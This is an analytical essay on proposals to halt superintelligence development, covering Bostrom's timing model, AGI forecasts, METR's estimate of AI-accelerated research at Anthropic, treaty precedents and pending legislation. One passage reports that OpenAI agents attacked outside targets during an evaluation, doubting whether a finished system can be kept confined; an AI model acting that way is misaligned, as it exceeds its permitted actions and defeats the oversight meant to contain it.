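Miotti compares the science of intelligence to the science of temperature before the thermometer. The comparison is fair, but it gives little reason to expect quick progress. In the early 1600s, Galileo and his contemporaries had crude instruments that showed changes in temperature. Daniel Fahrenheit proposed his scale in 1724, and in 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale based on the theory of heat. Miotti wants researchers to follow the same path from crude comparison to reliable measurement to theory, which took more than two centuries for temperature.

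Modern scientists would surely be faster, because there are many more of them, they have computers, and they know from the history of physics what they are trying to achieve. But early makers of thermometers could check their instruments against freezing and boiling water, which behave much the same everywhere, while Miotti's proposed reference point, the performance of human workers, varies by worker and task. Intelligence, unlike temperature, may also turn out not to be a single quantity, and Aguirre's definition of AGI already needs three properties.

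Regulators could use a crude measure long before anyone had the theory, as people used Fahrenheit's thermometer for more than a century before Kelvin. But a crude measure mainly helps them enforce a halt. For a halt to end safely, Miotti wants developers to predict what a system will be able to do before they build it, which requires the theory. The history of temperature therefore suggests that twenty years is optimistic for Phase 2, though one example from another science is weak evidence either way.

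Nobody has measured a rate of progress on alignment from which to calculate a finishing date. Amodei's year or two, Kokotajlo's decade and the comparison with the Greeks are all judgments by people who follow the field. AI could shorten the work by doing much of the research, and AI companies hope that it will. Lifland says he has allowed for this and still expects the work to take longer than a year or two. Relying on AI would be difficult in any case, because people would have to check alignment research done by systems whose own alignment is in doubt.

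Social adaptation is likely to be slower than either Amodei or the AI Futures Project allows. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, a period in which many legislatures would have held one election. If institutions are really that slow, an extra year or two would hardly be enough for Congress, though it might be enough for Anthropic's researchers.

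### What waiting costs

Under any proposal to wait, people will die before superintelligence arrives, some of them from diseases it might have cured. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the danger widely known, has made the most careful attempt to weigh this harm.

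Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a twenty-year halt. Superintelligence would not prevent all of these deaths and might cause many more, but their scale is why he rejects comparing its development to Russian roulette. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, because refusing the operation is also dangerous.

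His model covers only people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate the average person would live about another 1,400 years. Launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. This holds for any *p* below about 97%.

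The more useful version of the model lets people wait while safety research reduces *p*. The average person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting, so another year is worth it only if research that year lowers *p* by more than (1 − *p*)/40 − 1/1,400. When *p* is 20%, the threshold is about two percentage points.

The table applies this rule to some invented rates of progress, where research removes 5%, 10% or 30% of the remaining risk each year.

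| Chance of catastrophe if launched today | Best wait at 5% a year | Best wait at 10% a year | Best wait at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 8 months | 3 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| 80% | 18 years | 14 years | 7 years |
| 95% | 21 years | 15 years | 8 years |

Bostrom's own results show a similar pattern, with the best delay usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In this model, a twenty-year halt makes sense only for someone who is initially almost certain of disaster and expects safety research to progress slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept that description, but someone who puts the risk at 20% could not use the model to justify a halt that long.

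The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise average remaining life to 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which it rises only from 40 years to 60, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 33%. In the 50% row of the table, at 10% progress a year, the best delay rises from nine years to almost twenty. So the model supports a short delay mainly for people who expect superintelligence to more or less end aging.

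Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, as should people who would not stake their present life on a coin flip for a much longer one. A large improvement in the quality of life favors an earlier launch. The best date also differs from person to person, since someone old, ill or poor has more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than someone young and comfortable.

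The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he stressed that it leaves out factors needed to decide which timeline is best overall. His earlier work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts everyone who might ever live. In another model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Miotti and Aguirre both want to prevent the end of humanity, so a calculation that gives no weight to humanity's future is unlikely to persuade them.

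Bostrom's view about when to pause may be a bigger challenge to the two plans than his view about how long. He suggests moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it. Researchers could then study the real system, and he expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. If a halt begins before AGI exists, researchers spend those years working on substitutes.

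But this assumes that people can keep the finished system confined while they study it, and that its owners will wait. The OpenAI agents attacked outside targets when they were supposed to be undergoing an evaluation, which casts doubt on the first assumption. A company that already has AGI will also be under strong pressure to use it rather than wait. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

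The plans' main reply to concerns about the benefits lost by waiting is that other kinds of AI would continue. Aguirre's Tool AI would include superhuman systems for science, and *A Narrow Path* would leave systems like AlphaFold legal. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy even if companies never built anything more powerful. Defending Plan A, Kokotajlo instead told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

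The strength of the first reply depends on whether narrower AI can reduce deaths from aging and disease. In Bostrom's model, if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, without AGI, they could wait 50 years for the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. He doubts that such a change will come quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Still, anyone who wants a long halt has a strong reason to spend heavily on narrow medical AI, since every disease it cures would mean fewer deaths during the halt.

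## How the arrival estimates have fared since 2024

The benefits and sacrifices of a halt depend on when companies would otherwise build superintelligence. Miotti's range of three to fifteen years, counted from October 2024, runs from October 2027 to October 2039.

Aguirre gives odds instead of a range, citing forecasters with good track records who put the chance of AGI "by some definition" at 25% within one to two years and 50% within two to five. These odds come from two questions on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. One question is about "weak" AGI and the other about full AGI, so the shorter time in each pair presumably belongs to weak AGI. Counting from March 2025, this would give weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by March 2026 and a 50% chance by March 2027, and full AGI the same chances by March 2027 and March 2030.

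Nobody can refute either estimate yet. By mid-November 2026, no company had shown that it had built superintelligence, or AGI in Aguirre's demanding sense. But the earliest date in Miotti's range was still eleven months away. Only one of Aguirre's four dates had passed, and he had put the chance of AGI by then at 25%. People can, however, check whether AI has been improving as fast as the short estimates require.

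### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, he had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

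AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof.

According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were the main group whose predictions were too early. Things they predicted for the next six months generally took six to eighteen months. If the same correction applied to the three years that Miotti took from Altman, superintelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2033. The correction may not hold for three-year predictions, but it gives some idea of how much to discount chief executives' forecasts.

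The successes are mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone who doubts that AGI is close can therefore accept these scores and still ask why AI that is so good at hard problems has changed the economy so little. Adoption may be slow, or the tests may leave out much of what makes a worker useful.

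The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure, shows the same faster progress. The research institute Epoch combines results from many tests into a single score, so that people can compare models that took different tests. Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, but it has. No score on the index corresponds to superintelligence, so extending the trend to 2030 predicts a score but not what a system with that score could do.

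### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to solve this problem by measuring AI in terms of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR's researchers combined three sets of tasks. The easiest were 66 single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Combining them let METR plot six years of very different models on one graph.

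In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By April 2026 the best 80% horizon had reached three hours, which most of the forecasters Todd examined had not expected before the end of the year. METR revised its tasks in between, so the two 80% figures are only roughly comparable, but progress was clearly fast.

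The measure has since started to fail as models have improved, because METR has too few long tasks to test them. To show that a model has a horizon of forty hours, METR needs many tasks that take people about that long, and it has to measure how long people take. METR had already attributed the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5, more than twenty hours, to limited data, and in May 2026 it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

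Better tasks would not settle the arrival date either. Many people read METR's original study as showing that AGI was five years away, which Second Thoughts considered a misreading. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe this difficulty with their own model, which relied on time horizons. They wanted to know when a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, but they could not tell what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 they added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

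### The doubling at Anthropic

Until recently, one good reason to doubt the shortest estimates was that AI had not clearly made AI research much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in a confidential version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible.

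METR published the outside evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement behind this estimate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

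METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. This is the best evidence so far that the self-improvement Miotti and Aguirre fear has begun.

This evidence is still weak. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted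 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster too. That is a fair reason for the redactions, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment.

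The companies' other figures are harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey, partly for its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Even if the 12-fold estimate were accurate, overall progress might only double, because researchers who write code 12 times as fast still have to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic also said in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

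A rough calculation shows how a doubling would change Miotti's range. Suppose that fifteen years of work remained in October 2024, at the pace of that time, and that the pace doubled a year later. The remaining fourteen years would take seven, and superintelligence would arrive in October 2032 instead of October 2039, or in October 2035 with the figure of 1.4 for all developers. If only three years of work had remained, a doubled pace would have produced superintelligence in October 2026, which did not happen. So either more work remained, or scores on well-defined tasks are a poor measure of the work that matters. Miotti may also have allowed for some acceleration in his range, in which case this calculation counts it twice.

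One year of faster progress at one company is also too little to show that the pace will last. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. But Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

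The AI Futures Project has moved its AGI forecast both earlier and later this year. In February 2026 it judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*, and it moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

They reversed this in November, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI is, roughly, good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That level of ability is close to AGI as Aguirre defines it.

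Their reasoning starts from METR's two estimates, which together imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, their most aggressive forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then projected the trend forward in several ways. A projection based on the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does gave late 2027, and one based on the speedup that staff reported gave mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

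The results agree fairly well, but most depend on the same few months at the same company. If the true acceleration is closer to METR's lower figure of 1.3, much of the update disappears. Lifland and colleagues wrote the post quickly and say it may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions. Forecasters who moved their estimates from 2029 or later to 2027 within nine months could easily move them again. Still, their August model was wrong because it predicted too little acceleration, the same mistake Todd found in most other forecasts.

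Geoffrey Irving reached a similar view before METR published anything. He used to be chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and now helps run Resolution, an alignment nonprofit. In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026, he said he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, or mid-2028 to mid-2029. He accepts that it could take 10 to 20 years and hopes it will. His biggest uncertainty is whether AI will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgment and long-term planning. He thinks people make too much of this obstacle, but that opinion can't be tested with METR's measurements, which mostly cover tasks with easily checked answers.

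Metaculus forecasts, by contrast, moved later. The median dates Aguirre cited in March 2025 were about two years away for weak AGI and five for full AGI. On 26 July 2026, sixteen months later, Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which were still about two years away and now more than six. The forecasts are nonetheless much shorter than in 2020, when the same community expected AGI to take about fifty years, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The July figures predate METR's assessment, which may have changed the forecasts since.

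The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts and superforecasters. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and so would expect it somewhat later than 2050.

Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than any other group of forecasters he examined, and that experts underestimated it too. This is a reason to suspect that the panel also expects progress to be too slow. But a forecaster can greatly underestimate how quickly AI will improve on mathematics tests and still be right that it will take decades to do most people's jobs.

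### What forecasters mean by AGI

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the Forecasting Research Institute's survey with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027". Benaich doesn't define AGI, so Lee asks how anyone could judge a year later whether he was right. The institute instead asked its panel to predict when AI would outperform professionals in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work, while costing no more than five times as much as a person.

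| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, October 2024 | Superintelligence | October 2027 to October 2039 |
| Aguirre's cited odds, March 2025 | AGI "by some definition" | 50% by March 2027 to March 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Irving, June 2026 | Superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029, possibly 2036 to 2046 |
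| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Because of the condition about cost, an AI that could do an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary would not count for the institute's panel. It might still count as AGI for Aguirre, whose definition doesn't mention money. An AI that was superhuman at AI research might be poor at accounting and meet neither definition, but it could be more dangerous than an AI that met either one if it went on to build its successors.

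Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. Irving expects superintelligence about twenty years sooner than the institute's panel expects AGI, even though superintelligence is more powerful. If he is right, AI will meet the panel's definition of AGI long before 2050. He and the panel disagree about whether the progress of the last two years will extend to work that is hard to check, and whether AI research will keep getting faster as AI does more of it.

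Someone who has to plan now should take 2028 seriously but also allow for later dates. The evidence since 2024 has made the three-year end of Miotti's range look less like a chief executive's attempt to impress investors, but it has not ruled out the fifteen-year end or much later dates.

### Whether the date matters

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the exact date hardly matters because the control problem is unsolved, which is true whatever the date. Irving says the AI companies' current plans could work, but that all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. This limit on the evidence would be just as worrying if superintelligence were thirty years away.

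The date superintelligence arrives affects whether the problem will still be unsolved by then. An arrival in 2050 would give researchers more than two decades to work on it even if governments do nothing, compared with about two years if it arrives in 2028. The date also determines whether a halt can begin in time and which measures have to come first.

To compare three dates, suppose the halt in *A Narrow Path* takes full effect at the end of 2027 and lasts exactly twenty years, to the end of 2047.

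If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028, the halt would delay it by at least 19 years. Governments would have about a year from now to impose the national bans and the limits on data centers, and the international institutions of Phase 1 would have to wait until those were in force. Nearly all the science would have to happen during the halt. *Keep the Future Human* would have a similar problem. Aguirre thinks governments can start immediately with oversight and liability, but liability deters a company only if it expects that someone could sue it afterward. With so little time, he would have to rely mostly on the compute caps, and on a quick agreement with China to make them effective.

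If arrival comes at the end of 2035, the guaranteed delay falls to 12 years, but governments could negotiate a treaty first and still have time to enforce it. Miotti would have less reason to put national bans before international consensus. Aguirre would probably lose least in this scenario, because regulators would have years to learn how to judge a safety case before a company submitted one for a dangerous system.

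An arrival date of 2050 would be awkward for both proposals. Miotti's halt would end three years before anyone could have built superintelligence, so it would have no guaranteed benefit. People would have lived for twenty years with a ban on using AI to improve AI, and the prohibitions would be due to expire just as they became necessary. The institutions and the science would still be valuable, and governments could extend the halt, but they could also have started it in 2040 and avoided more than a decade of restrictions. Aguirre's halt has no end date, so it would not expire too soon, but his cap would be a problem. If AGI were 24 years away, many models trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP would come nowhere near it, and the cap would forbid them all, including some of the Tool AI he wants people to have. His liability rules would do much less harm in the meantime, because the strictest apply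 only to AGI as he defines it.

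## Could a halt begin before superintelligence arrives?

Under current forecasts, governments have anywhere from a year or two to more than twenty years to put a halt into force. The dates of their many past attempts to control dangerous technologies give some idea of how much time they would need.

### How long earlier agreements took

The figures in brackets in the table are years since the first prominent public proposal for each agreement. For the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that proposal was a speech by President Eisenhower at the United Nations. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a stop to nuclear tests four months later. Ireland proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, diplomats in Geneva took up a chemical weapons ban in 1968, and the Nordic countries proposed worldwide controls on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1983.

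| Agreement | Proposed | Signed | In force | Inspection or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | June 1946 | Never | Never | Never |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 (2.9) | July 1957 (3.6) | First inspections about 1962 (8) |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 (9.3) | October 1963 (9.5) | No inspectors; countries used their own detectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 (9.7) | March 1970 (11.4) | First full inspection agreement 1972 (13) |
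| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 (25) | April 1997 (29) | 1997 (29) |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | September 1987 (4) | January 1989 (6) | No inspectors; countries report their own data |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 (3.1) | August 2024 (3.3) | First bans February 2025 (3.8); some duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 (6.6 and 7.3) |

Even the fastest of these took more than three years to enter into force. If governments proposed a binding halt in December 2026, at the speed of the AI Act it would take effect in spring 2030, later than Irving expects superintelligence but earlier than Metaculus forecasters expect AGI. At the IAEA's speed, inspectors would start work around the end of 2034, and at the speed of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the mid-2050s. The European Union can also pass laws that bind even members that voted against them, an advantage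 that a global halt would lack.

The quick agreements were reached quickly mainly because negotiators left out or postponed the hardest part. For years, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need. In July 1963 they and Britain dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished the text in less than two weeks. Atmospheric tests did not require inspections, because each side could detect them with its own instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Eisenhower had proposed, offered countries help with nuclear power and did not require them to give up any weapons. It began inspecting reactors only several years after it opened.

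Formal negotiation of the Montreal Protocol took about nine months. A few companies made most of the chemicals it restricted, and the largest of them, DuPont, was already working on substitutes. Countries at first agreed only to halve their use of the main chemicals, and accepted a full phase-out later. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

AI resembles the ozone case in one respect, the small number of companies involved. Few make advanced chips, and few can afford to train leading models. Countries could also copy the test ban and begin with what they can observe from outside, such as very large data centers, which need a lot of power and show up in satellite images. But the three nuclear powers kept testing underground, which they could tolerate because fallout from tests in the atmosphere was the more urgent harm. If a halt on AI covered only the largest data centers,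 somebody might build superintelligence in a smaller one.

Lists like this also make agreements look easier than they are, because they rarely include failed proposals. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests, has still not entered into force. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in June 1946, failed completely. It would have created an international authority to control all dangerous atomic activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls worked, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto.

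The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a little over three years after the proposal. As late as July, the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date, so the diplomats had about four years less than American intelligence expected. A negotiation over AI could break down over the same issue if the leading country won't give up its lead before the controls work and its rival won't accept controls while the lead lasts.

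How long an agreement took also depends on when one starts counting. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took nine years from Nehru's appeal, but under five from the start of formal talks. Counting from October 2024, when Miotti published his plan, a halt on superintelligence would take effect in early 2028 if it moved at the AI Act's speed. But Miotti, like Nehru, could not bind the countries whose behavior he wanted to change, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a halt.

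The biggest difference is that the older agreements could arrive late and still do a lot of good. Countries had accumulated tens of thousands of tons of chemical weapons by the time the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and inspectors could watch them being destroyed. A later Montreal Protocol would have meant a thinner ozone layer and more skin cancer. A halt on superintelligence that starts a year after superintelligence exists would probably achieve nothing.

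### Acting in layers

The best defense of the plans is that national laws can start a halt before there is a treaty. In a passage quoted by dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, an expert panel convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly also argued that governments should start work at once, because AGI could emerge before 2030 and governance systems take years to establish. But the panel's own proposals were slow, including a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

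In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, propose that governments build an "Off Switch" before deciding whether to halt. By this they mean the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. Governments that disagree about whether a halt is necessary could still agree that they should be able to impose one. If they built this capacity in advance, a halt could begin in a crisis as soon as they decided on it. But an off switch needs many of the same chip registers and inspection rights as a halt, so governments that dislike the halt may resist the preparations too.

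Some layers would take much longer than others. The times below are rough estimates, based partly on the precedents above and partly on recent American practice.

| Layer | What it needs | Rough lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops its own training | A decision by executives | Days |
| Export restrictions on chips | Existing law and officials to grant licenses | Days to months |
| Reports of large training runs and incidents | A legal power and a reporting form | Months to a year |
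| National ban on the largest training runs | A new law and a list of large data centers | One to two years, if a majority wants it |
| New liability rules | A new law, then court cases | One to two years to pass, longer to test in court |
| Licenses based on safety tests | Reliable tests and people qualified to run them | Several years |
| International inspection | An agreement, inspectors and access to sites | Three to eight years or more |
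| Limits built into chips | New designs, and replacement of existing chips | Several years or more |

Governments can act within days when the legal powers and the officials are already in place. On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule took effect that Thursday and requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to keep America ahead, but a government could use the same power to enforce a halt.

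Reporting rules can also be introduced quickly by executive order, but a later president can revoke them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and within three months his administration was using a 1950 law to make them comply. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Tests and audits take much longer. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined clause by clause what it would take to implement the federal law on advanced AI that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She thinks Congress could set up the transparency requirements quickly because companies and states already have templates. But nobody has agreed on how to measure self-improvement or loss of control, and there are no certified assessors yet to measure them. Definitions can take years as well. Congress passed a law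 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents count.

A lack of staff could undermine even a mandatory test. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company could release its model if the government's evaluators did not finish by a deadline. The American center that would run the test receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

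Aguirre's safety cases and Miotti's limits on capabilities both depend on tests of this kind. A legislature could avoid waiting for the science by refusing all licenses until reliable tests exist, but that would amount to a ban on advanced development, which is much harder to pass than a licensing law.

Chip tracking falls in between. Governments could require sellers to record new customers within months, but they would also have to find the chips already sold, including smuggled ones. Limits built into the hardware would take longer, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and data centers would have to replace the old ones.

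All the quick layers apply only within one country. Suppose American companies are two years from superintelligence and Chinese companies are three. An American halt that begins today would delay the earliest arrival by one year. Cutting off Chinese companies' access to American chips could delay it further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If he is right, an American halt combined with strict export controls might delay superintelligence by several years. However, he is defending the administration's controls, so he has a political reason to say that China is behind.

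### What legislators have done

With its Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI is trying to shorten the lead time by persuading legislators one at a time. Its staff and volunteers brief politicians, officials and journalists, then ask them to take a public position on policies against superintelligence. In a pilot campaign in Britain, more than 20 parliamentarians did so in under three months. ControlAI says this was more than a third of those it had briefed.

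By September 2026 the numbers had grown to more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, who signed a letter published by ControlAI asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban and seek an international agreement. The letter supported the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. The government declined to back it.

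This is substantial progress for a small campaign, but the signatories are only about one in twenty members of the two houses. Sobel used a procedure that lets an MP without a government post propose a bill in a short speech, and bills proposed this way rarely pass without government support. Even if Britain passed a law, its reach would be limited. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google could move the prohibited work abroad.

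Burnham did take up the idea of using Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. On 30 November he told MPs that he wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: human control, transparency about risks, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them is a ban, and the leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 November 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, companies might have a superhuman AI researcher before that meeting.

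In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* puts the pause's general threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap. Companies could not train or modify covered systems during the pause. Penalties for breaking the rules could include forced dissolution for companies, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

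The bill shows how hard it is to define superintelligence broadly enough to be safe and narrowly enough to pass. Its definition rests partly on ability and partly on whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. Sponsors could narrow the wording, but companies could argue over every exception in court.

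Both versions of the bill were still in committee in the autumn. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. But Trump, who remains president until January 2029, could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He also issued an executive order this year that rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Unless he changes his mind or his party turns against him, an American ban will probably wait until 2029, which is too late if superintelligence arrives in 2028.

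Trump has supported voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. Auditors and better records could help regulators enforce a halt later, but they would not stop a company that decided to build superintelligence.

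### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have made some progress in talking about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, scheduled the next round of talks for November.

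On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent presented this as a major achievement. AsiaOne's account describes the leaders' agreement but no separate session of the dialogue.

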